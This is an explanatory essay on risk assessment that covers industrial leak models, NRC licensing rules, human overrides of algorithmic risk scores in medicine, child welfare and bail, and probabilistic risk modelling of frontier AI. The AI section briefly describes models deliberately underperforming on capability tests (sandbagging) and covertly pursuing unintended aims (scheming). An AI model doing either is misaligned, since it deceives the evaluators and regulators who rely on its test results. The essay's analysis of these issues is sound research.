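In oil, gas and chemical plants, analysts estimate how often large leaks will occur from databases of past leaks. Most of the recorded leaks are small ones from worn seals and loose fittings, but major accidents have resulted from brittle metal, wrong design calculations and mistakes in reconnecting equipment. Averaging can also mislead. If brittle fracture is possible at only 1% of installations and analysts spread its frequency over all of them, they underestimate it a hundredfold at the installations where it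 can happen.

The models can make a plant less safe. Because the databases classify leaks by type of equipment, a design with fewer *flanges* (bolted joints between pipes) has a lower calculated risk. Miller reports that some companies have welded the joints for this reason, although flanges make equipment easier to isolate, inspect and repair. This is an example of causal Goodhart, because removing flanges lowers the calculated risk without necessarily preventing the mistakes that cause major accidents.

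Miller now relies on written arguments about which accidents are plausible and what would stop them. To decide how strong a control room's wall should be, he would choose the worst leak that engineers could reasonably foresee, such as one from a 25-millimetre hole in the worst place, and calculate the blast it would cause. Anyone can follow this argument, and the company can defend it in court after an accident. But deciding that a 50-millimetre hole is not reasonably foreseeable is still a judgment about probability. Miller thinks experts can judge whether a failure is plausible, but not how probable a rare one is.

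Miller reports that his approach has succeeded every time, with regulators' approval and large cost savings. This is his own account, and neither approval nor lower cost shows that the plants are safer. His complaint about insights also conflicts with the examples of the airlock at Tooele and the missing shuttle scenarios, probably because those analysts traced how a particular system could fail, while Miller is criticising models that apply average leak rates to a list of equipment.

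### Discretion, cost and targets

Apostolakis and the guide both acknowledge that the NRC leaves much to the judgment of its staff, who can approve or refuse a request without a formula for combining the evidence. The staff could have the same weakness as the counsellors and psychiatrists who weighed evidence informally in Meehl's studies.

Defenders of the NRC's discretion can point out that a company has to document its data, methods and assumptions, and that the NRC normally makes these public, so outsiders can challenge a weak argument. Companies that approve their own changes under an agreed process can't use this discretion themselves, and must ask the NRC if a result exceeds the guideline. Numbers can also hide bad reasoning. Miller suspects that companies and regulators like complex models partly because nobody can blame them for failing to understand one.

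Another objection is that extra layers of protection cost money without a measured benefit. The NRC answers that defence in depth protects against failures that nobody has foreseen, so a PRA can't include its full benefit. This is reasonable, but it could justify any number of layers, and a company can't work out when to stop from the guide's call for a "reasonable balance" among them. The PRA can at least help identify requirements that matter little. Apostolakis cites an NRC study of cases in which plants reported violating their design requirements in 1998, and only 1% of these had any safety significance.

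Finally, a numerical guideline can become a target. A company could split a change that raises risk by 4 in a million into five that each raise it by 0.8 in a million. Each would then fall in Region III, where the company usually doesn't have to calculate the plant's total risk. Or it could combine a change that makes a common accident more likely with one that makes earthquakes less dangerous, and report almost no net increase. The guide addresses both tactics by advising companies to track the cumulative effect of their changes and not to trade a higher risk from common events for a lower risk from rare ones.

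Closer scrutiny of results near a limit gives companies less reason to aim just below it, and a company can't satisfy the defence-in-depth principle by adjusting a failure rate. But a probabilistic risk assessment contains hundreds of assumptions, and a company that chooses the more favourable option each time can lower the estimated risk without doing anything a reviewer would call wrong.

### Part 53

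In 2019 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write licensing rules for reactors of any type by the end of 2027. The existing rules had been developed for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other designs had to ask for exemptions. While the NRC was writing the new rules, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank, asked it to accept methods other than probabilistic risk assessment, as a 2024 law had directed, but to keep an overall measure of risk. In May 2025 an executive order also directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale.

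The NRC issued the resulting rule, Part 53, in March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April (NRC, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, 2026). Companies can still use the older rules (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

Part 53 still combines risk models with traditional engineering, and it still requires defence in depth. Under the eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements*, a company must carry out a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), another systematic risk evaluation or a mixture of the two, and use it alongside other engineering methods. It must also analyse a set of serious accidents deterministically, using cautious assumptions and relying only on designated safety equipment and the permitted human actions.

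The new rules nevertheless give risk analysis more influence over the design. The NRC's *Part 53* page explains that they drop the *single failure criterion*, which requires a safety system to work even if any one component fails. Under that criterion, a plant needs a second pump however reliable the first one is. The NRC says the criterion doesn't account for how much each component matters, and expects risk evaluation, defence in depth and monitoring to protect safety better. Dropping it may well save money on parts that hardly affect safety. But the criterion also protected people when the analyst's estimate of a failure rate was wrong, and that protection now depends more on how strictly the NRC applies defence in depth.

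The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has usually preferred sparsely populated reactor sites, which limit the harm from an accident even if the calculated probability of one is far too low. Companies may still propose a reactor within a town of more than about 25,000 people if they can show that the reactor's benefits to society justify the risk.

These changes come at a time when risk is hard to model, because new types of reactor have little operating experience. Siu lists "proving" that a plant is safe among the doubtful uses of PRA. In August 2026 the NRC issued a revised trial guide, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities*, on when a PRA for a reactor not cooled by ordinary water is good enough to use.

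Part 53 may also strengthen the incentive to produce a low risk estimate. Regulatory Guide 1.174 is optional and its limits are approximate, but the eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires overall measures of risk that meet objectives acceptable to the NRC. A company that misses its objective can't get a licence by this route, so it has more to gain from a favourable assumption than the owner of an existing plant asking for more time to make repairs.

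NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by as much as half, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC has also proposed changes to the older licensing rules, and that another proposal would let companies rely on earlier design approvals and tests by the energy and defence departments. Faster reviews leave less time to find a bad assumption before a plant opens, but owners under Part 53 must update their risk analyses at least every five years.

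## Does it help when people can override an AI system's risk score?

The NRC's staff can refuse a request that passes every numerical test. Doctors, judges and child-protection workers can similarly *override* a software-generated risk score, or depart from its recommendation. They handle thousands of cases a year, so researchers can check whether their overrides help.

### More than half must be right

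Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer reverses 80 decisions. Thirty of those were errors, which she corrects, but the other 50 were right and she makes them wrong. The total number of errors is now:

100 − 30 + 50 = 120

If a reviewer reverses n decisions based on an AI system's risk score and is right in a share q of them, the number of errors changes by n(1 − 2q). Overriding the score therefore reduces errors only if the reviewer is right in more than half of the reversals.

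This reviewer has some skill, since she found 30 errors in the 80 decisions she reversed, and 80 decisions picked at random would have contained about eight. But her reversals reduce the total number of errors only if the system was wrong in more than half of them. That is hard to achieve when the system is right 90% of the time, and it gets harder as the system improves. She might do better by reversing fewer decisions. If she reversed only the 30 she was surest about, and 20 of those were errors, the total number of errors would drop to 90. An expert who treats every unusual case as a broken leg will reverse far too many decisions.

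The condition changes if some errors are worse than others. Suppose that missing a dangerous infection is 50 times as bad as checking a healthy patient. A doctor who treats a patient as high risk against the system's advice then needs to be right only about 2% of the time, while a doctor who dismisses an alarm needs to be right about 98% of the time.

### Cost as a proxy for illness

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used example and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. But Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent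 on treating them.

Two patients may have equally severe diabetes, but one has medical bills of $9,000 a year and the other only $6,000 because she struggles to get appointments. A model that predicts costs perfectly will rank the second patient lower. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the bias would raise Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The study is strong evidence that people have to judge what a model should predict, but weaker evidence for letting them override individual scores. A doctor reviewing one patient at a time might have moved a few up the list, but would have had trouble seeing the pattern, which the researchers found by comparing many patients' scores with their health. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from people "on the loop", who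 step in for exceptions, and people "over the loop", who set the objectives and review overall results. Someone over the loop would have had the best chance of noticing that cost was the wrong target.

### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is hard to recognise early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical records software covers about half of US patients, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour.

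In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, using nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. It did so 63% of the time, while Epic's fact sheet gave 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients an alarm could have helped most.

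Epic disputed the study (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis ranged from about 6% to 11%, depending on which of three standard definitions was used. Whether a doctor's override is right can therefore depend on how sepsis is defined.

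A later study of 77,000 patients helps explain the poor results. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions*, 2024). The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs of the doctors' suspicion, such as the tests and antibiotics they ordered. If so, a doctor who felt reassured because the score matched her judgment was partly relying on that same judgment. In two county emergency departments in 2023, the typical alarm gave doctors no advance warning (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency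 departments*).

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The second version ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time and did better than the first in all four systems. The figure was still 80% to 90% for scores from before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. These results may somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the alarms were already in use and could have prompted some of the tests and treatments that the study used to identify sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

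Even the better model produces many false alarms. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston that had not adjusted the model. The model ranked patients correctly 86% of the time when the researchers used each patient's highest score, but only 62% when they assessed the scores hour by hour, as doctors see them. The hourly measure showed 24 false alarms for each true one.

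A nurse who ignored all of these alarms would be right 96% of the time. But if a missed case is 50 times as bad as a needless check, ignoring them is justified only if she would be right at least 98% of the time, so she should respond. If a missed case is only 20 times as bad, the threshold is about 95%, and the hospital might as well switch the alarm off. Choosing between these figures requires a judgment about harm and about what else the nurse could do with her time, which cannot be settled by the study.

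Many hospitals let staff silence an alarm for several hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour silence, the model's ranking was barely better than chance. A doctor who silences a false alarm early in a patient's stay can unknowingly override a true one later.

### Calls about children

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score based on public records about the family. They also know what the caller said, which the score leaves out.

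Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The workers' overrides reduced the gap between Black and white children that the tool's decisions would have produced. The main findings held when the researchers reran the original study's analysis with corrected data from the county. But a smaller racial gap doesn't by itself show that the workers chose the right families to investigate.

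A technical fault in the county's software, which showed some workers wrong scores for a time, allowed a more direct test. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, so they must have noticed a problem from other information. This is good evidence that human reviewers can protect people from a malfunction, but weaker evidence that they help when the software works as intended.

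*Better Together?* (2025), a newer field experiment, compares child-protection workers who had a score with workers who didn't. It finds that the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Across all risk levels, the score lowered the share of Black children whom workers chose to investigate by 13 percentage points, although the estimate is imprecise. This is compatible with the finding from Stapleton's group, despite the apparent conflict, because that group compared the tool alone with workers who had it, while the experiment compared workers with and without it. Workers and score together may have treated children more equally than either would have alone.

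### Sixty-two bail judges

Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, along with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of being arrested again. They overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

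These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone below a certain score, and their cases show how often that whole group gets into trouble. The researchers fitted a line through all the judges' results and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone in that group. They repeated this for different scores to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had decided.

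They also had to separate a judge's strictness from her skill. A judge who releases 80% of defendants may prefer to take fewer risks than one who releases 90%. The researchers therefore compared her with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. If the defendants she releases get into more trouble than the algorithm's, she is worse at choosing whom to release.

At the same release rates, defendants released by judges missed court or were arrested 2.4 percentage points more often than those the algorithm would have released. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than if they had released people at random, though that second figure is very uncertain and could be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. Among the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone.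 By this estimate, the city was jailing 17% of defendants without lowering the rate of missed court dates and arrests among those it released.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. With 62 judges, that is only about six people, and the estimates are too noisy to identify each of them with confidence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also treats the result as suggestive because the sample is small. But it doesn't look like pure luck, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

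More experienced judges did no better. The better judges overrode the algorithm at least as often as the others, but they seem to have made better use of facts it ignored. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to characteristics such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for serious violence. They jailed more low-risk defendants, with no measurable reduction in misconduct.

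The judges' effect on racial disparities also varied. About a third of them treated white and non-white defendants of equal risk more alike than the algorithm would have, and the more accurate judges tended to be fairer. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Overrides reduced the racial gap in Allegheny County but widened it in Kentucky, and a general right to override would have permitted both results.

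Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode a test ended up with worse employees. When doctors departed from the guidelines for an irregular heartbeat, nothing measurable in the patients' condition justified most of those departures.

### A hundred experiments

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Together they tended to lose accuracy in decisions, and did better in tasks such as writing.

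Much depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people were right 55% of the time. Together they were right 69% of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. In another experiment, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. People who were good at the task were probably also better at telling when to trust the AI.

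If a hospital isn't willing to let software decide alone, the important comparison is between doctors who use the software and doctors who don't. In the experiments, people working with AI usually did better than people alone. The experiments also used systems from 2023 or earlier. More capable AI could give people better advice, but judging by Vaccaro's results, it could also make it harder for them to improve on what the AI would decide alone.

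### When the reviewer adds nothing

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. A doctor may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a sick patient because no alarm went off. If a reviewer approves everything, the system in the first example still makes 100 errors, even though the organisation has paid for the review.

In June 2017, a tool used in American immigration detention stopped recommending release. It then recommended detention much more often, but officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone.

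People can also follow a score to protect themselves from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. This fits the idea that judges feel safer being lenient when they can point to the recommendation if the defendant commits a crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Defendant misconduct barely changed, so public scrutiny altered the judges' decisions without making them noticeably more accurate.

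The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*. People who have seen an algorithm make an error may stop trusting it even when it is still more accurate than they are, as *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) explains. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical in general could therefore replace one problem with the other, so they need to be sceptical specifically of scores that are likely to be wrong.

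A doctor who looks at the score first and always accepts it will miss every case of sepsis that the model misses. A hospital could reduce this problem by asking doctors to record their own assessment before they see the score, though that takes time.

### Article 14 and Green's objection

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act also says they should remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

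These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force that July and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and the courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that human oversight policies require something most people cannot do. Algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but when they depart from it, they are typically wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen found no gain in accuracy from the advice, but *Man and machine* and Green himself report a gain. Green also worries that having a human reviewer makes a flawed algorithm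 look acceptable and shifts blame for its mistakes from the agency that bought it to the reviewer. He proposes that agencies show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the planned form of oversight works, before they use it.

The later bail study supports Green's view of the average reviewer. Article 14 requires that people be able to reverse a decision, but its list doesn't include checking whether their reversals are right more often than wrong. A company could give training, authority and a stop button to the reviewer in the first example, and she might still raise the number of errors from 100 to 120.

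But the Allegheny workers who resisted wrong scores were doing what Article 14 calls for. If an agency had removed them because they were less accurate on ordinary days, it would have lost that protection. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points out that accuracy may not be a court's only goal, and suggests keeping the power to override for data errors and unusual facts about a case. A defendant may also reasonably want a person to hear an argument that the score couldn't include, even if that person is no better at predicting crime.

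### What the better reviewers had

People's clearest advantage over the system was *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the system didn't have. The hotline workers had heard the call, and the better judges paid attention to mental health and drug use. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which AI predictions helped radiologists make more correct decisions, on average, only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's circumstances. But having extra facts isn't enough, since all the judges received the same kind of report and most used the extra facts badly.

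*Feedback* should help reviewers learn which facts matter, although none of these studies tested this directly. A bail judge may hear about it when someone she released commits a crime, but she never learns whether someone she jailed would have stayed out of trouble. That may be why experience didn't improve the judges' results. A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alarm can usually find out within days whether she was right.

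The evidence on time is also indirect. Bail hearings in the study generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges had usually decided beforehand from the written report. The better judges had no more time than the others, so time can't explain why they did better. But a judge who doesn't question the defendant is unlikely to learn anything that isn't in the report. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers see the system's confidence and limits when they decide, practise on cases where it is known to be wrong, and suffer no career penalty for slowing down the work.

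An organisation that records overrides can find out which reviewers help. Eighty reversals may be enough to identify the reviewer in the first example, since someone who was right half the time would have less than a 2% chance of getting 30 or fewer right. The organisation could then require a second opinion for her overrides and let more successful reviewers decide alone. This works for sepsis because the hospital can check whether a patient had it whichever way the doctor decides, provided it also follows up the patients whose alarms she dismissed. A court can't simply count correct overrides, because it never sees what the people it jailed would have done if released. It would need a comparison between judges like the one Angelova and colleagues made.

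## Can the risks of the most capable AI models be given probabilities?

A hospital can check how often its sepsis alarm was right, but developers of *frontier AI models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have no such record for the harms that worry them most, such as an epidemic or a huge cyberattack planned with a model's help. They mostly test what a model can do and promise stronger safeguards once it passes a set level of skill. Skill is a source of risk, but the harm also depends on who uses the model, how often they try and how well their targets defend themselves.

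The non-profit SaferAI led an attempt to include those factors. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues want to turn test results into statements such as "if a model scores above this level, we can be 90% confident that the expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion". So far they have applied the method in depth only to cybercrime.

### From a test score to an expected loss

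Analysts first choose a scenario by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues started with 560 combinations and kept a small set, mostly plausible ones that resembled past attacks or that AI seemed likely to change. Analysts then split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the loss if it does. They divide the chance of success further into steps that must all succeed for the attack to work.

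Suppose criminal groups extort money from companies. The figures here are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 2% |
| Loss per success | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $40 million | $180 million |

AI no more than doubles any single factor, but the expected loss becomes four and a half times as large.

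For the column without AI, analysts can use crime statistics and accounts of past attacks. Murray and colleagues tested their review process by giving a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities after secretly falsifying three of them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one expert could spot deliberately falsified figures.

The column with AI depends much more on expert judgment. The experts look at a task from a *benchmark*, a standard set of test problems, and imagine a model that can solve it and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate each factor for attackers who have that model, giving a best guess and a range. They work alone at first, then discuss their answers and revise them. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve for each factor, so analysts can later use a new model's test score to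 read an estimate off the curve without questioning the experts again. Unlike Cooke's method, this one weights all experts equally.

One scenario can take the experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity specialists. Its estimates rose with the difficulty of the task and closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts. This agreement is weak support for the model's estimates, because nobody knows which human group was right. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also warn that the method may be circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk is in question.

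Finally, a computer picks a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. This technique, called *Monte Carlo simulation*, produces a distribution of expected losses.

### How the errors multiply

Suppose the analysts know the number of attempts per group but are unsure of the other three factors. For each, there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between a third of their best guess and three times it. If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, because one guess may be too high while another is too low. If they all go the same way, nothing cancels. Assuming that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the uncertainty in the product is:

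independent errors: 3^√3 ≈ 7

errors that move together: 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

If the errors are independent, the 90% range around the expected loss of $180 million runs from about $27 million to $1.2 billion, and the chance that the expected loss exceeds $1 billion is 7%. If the errors move together, the range runs from about $7 million to $4.9 billion, and the chance rises to 20%. A regulator who tolerated a 10% chance would approve the AI model in the first case and reject it in the second, although the best guess and range for each input are the same in both. As with the two backup pumps, the result depends on whether independence is assumed.

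The errors are probably correlated. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model that helps with one stage of an attack will probably help with others. Easier attacks should also attract more attackers, a link that Murray and colleagues leave out of their calculations. However, they draw all the values in each round from a single expert, which preserves that expert's general optimism or pessimism.

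This doesn't help with a mistake that all the experts share. The tests may understate what a model can do, because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed (known as *sandbagging*). Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such an understatement would make every scenario look safer at once, and that the probability of it could matter more than anything else in the risk model.

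Splitting a scenario into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate and to match with a test, but it adds errors. Ten factors that were each uncertain by a factor of 3 would give a combined uncertainty of a factor of about 32 if they were independent and 59,000 if they moved together. Analysts could try to estimate how the factors are linked, but ten factors form 45 pairs, and there is little data on any of them. An expert who estimates a whole step at once can also allow for routes that nobody has written down. Murray and colleagues therefore avoid splitting a step when they have data on how often the whole step succeeds.

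### Networks and bands

A *Bayesian network* can include some of these links. It is a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that influence it. Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be strong or weak at helping attackers. With a strong model, each of two steps succeeds 90% of the time, and with a weak one 10% of the time. Each step then succeeds half the time on average, so an analyst who treated them as independent would put the chance of both at 25%. The network gives:

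0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41%

It can also incorporate new evidence. If the first step succeeds, the chance that the model is strong rises to 90%, and the chance that the second step succeeds rises from 50% to 82%.

Murray and colleagues use a simple network to combine their steps. Some of the workshop's organisers had earlier proposed a fuller one, with less detail about each attack and more about the wider system, including the defences. It is meant to estimate the chance of crossing a limit that would trigger a response, such as pausing the model's release. But an event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions can need 1,024 separate probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it has trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

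Wisakanto and colleagues, who adapted PRA to AI in 2025, ask for less precision. Assessors examine a model's abilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect, and trace paths from these to harm. They then place each path in a broad band of likelihood and a band of severity. Murray and colleagues quote the formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

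With invented values of 90%, 5% and 2%, the answer is 0.0009. An assessor might report this as "between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000", which reflects her uncertainty better than a single figure. But if misuse is three times as likely as she thought, the answer is 0.0027, which belongs in the next band up. A band is also little help if the risk limit lies inside it.

### Failures that nobody can specify

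Jackson and colleagues accept an important part of the case against such models. Classical PRA assumes that engineers can mostly specify in advance how a system might fail. That is harder for a language model than for a pump that does the same job for decades, because people use the model for whatever they think of, its wrong answers can look right, and its next version may have new abilities. Most current risk models also describe a single attack against fixed defences, while real attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

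They still call for more quantitative modelling, because a government can't tell from test scores whether a safeguard reduces risk enough or whether cyberattacks deserve more attention than biological weapons. They also recommend using several models built on different assumptions. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but the same answer about which of three safeguards would prevent the most. As with the teams at the ammonia store, though, this agreement might only be the result of a shared mistake.

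Since no set of scenarios covers every danger, Jackson and colleagues think many current estimates are in effect lower bounds on the total risk. That makes them better for stopping a release than for approving one. If the estimated risk from the listed scenarios exceeds the limit, the total risk does too, provided the analysts haven't overestimated it, but the total could still exceed the limit even if the estimate doesn't.

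Checking the estimates is the hardest part. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes that these risk models describe haven't happened. Cybercrime estimates are the easiest to check because attacks are common. One of Murray and colleagues' models predicts that once AI models master a particular benchmark, a certain type of criminal group will carry out many more extortion attacks, enough for security companies to notice. If that doesn't happen, the risk model is probably wrong. An increase would be harder to interpret because AI models and defences change at the same time. As more criminals use AI, it will also become harder to find out what they could have done without it. Researchers can partly address this with trials that give an AI model to some volunteers but not others, but such trials test only single steps.

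### Asking insurers about imagined disasters

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem starts earlier, because nobody has yet thought of some of the events that need probabilities. Knight's "uncertainty" was about odds that nobody can measure, but here analysts don't have a complete list of events, so probability loses much of its meaning. Kaplan and Garrick would have added an "other" category to the list. Murray and colleagues agree that a model should normally have a term for the routes to success it leaves out, but they set that term to zero to keep their own model simple.

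Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group should write detailed accounts of imaginary disasters and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost. Both groups would repeat this regularly, so that fewer disasters remain unimagined. The idea comes from an American government programme that gives insurers a detailed description of an imaginary terrorist attack and asks them to estimate their losses.

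If a disaster happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, the expected yearly loss is λξ. An analyst who doesn't take part in such exercises might still think of the disaster, with probability π. On average she underestimates the yearly loss by:

(1 − π)λξ

A disaster that happens once in 200 years and costs $50 billion has an expected cost, λξ, of $250 million a year. If an assessor has a 40% chance of thinking of it, her estimate leaves out $150 million a year on average.

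This assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right on average. Insurers learn from claims, but an imagined disaster produces none, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no "reality check". They add random errors to the imagined losses, but the errors average zero. If underwriters consistently guess too high, the exercise could make the total less accurate. The terrorism programme is also a precedent only for estimating losses, and the frequency of an attack that has never happened is harder to judge.

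A scenario that specifies the street and morning of an attack has almost no chance of happening exactly as described, so someone has to judge how many similar attacks it represents. Murray and colleagues have to make the same judgment when they use a few scenarios to represent all cybercrime.

The best argument for the proposal is that it separates imagining disasters from estimating their probability. Writers can invent something terrifying, and underwriters who didn't write it can judge it very unlikely. The exercise could therefore reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, unless the underwriters are as frightened as the writers. A detailed account may also show where someone could have stopped the disaster, which is useful even if the probability is badly wrong. But the exercise doesn't help with disasters nobody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have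 imagined many may become too confident that they have covered them all.

### Safety cases for AI

Developers could instead argue that a model is safe by writing a safety case, as owners of offshore platforms do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published sketches of them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that this work has borrowed the name from older industries but left out much of the practice. The AI work concentrates on showing that a finished model is safe to release because tests didn't find anything dangerous. An aircraft maker has to show how decisions throughout the design reduced the danger, not only that its plane didn't crash during testing.

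Feakins and colleagues propose that a developer identify hazards before training begins and keep a log of them until it retires the model. To stop a model from helping someone make a chemical weapon, the developer might look for dangerous information in the training data, train the model to refuse requests for such help, and then add further safeguards because that training is imperfect. A named person or organisation would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The developer can do all this without calculating the probability of an attack. Feakins and colleagues doubt that many quantitative methods from older industries will work for frontier AI.

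They don't avoid the question of how much risk is acceptable, however. One of their examples is a training method from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, that cut the rate of *scheming* (covertly pursuing aims the developer didn't intend) from over 10% to under 1%. That rate measures how often models scheme rather than how likely they are to cause harm, and somebody still has to decide whether it is low enough. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British rule that a risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, but they note that the harm from human extinction seems to be infinite. If so, no precaution could be too expensive, and a developer couldn't use the rule to decide when to stop adding precautions.

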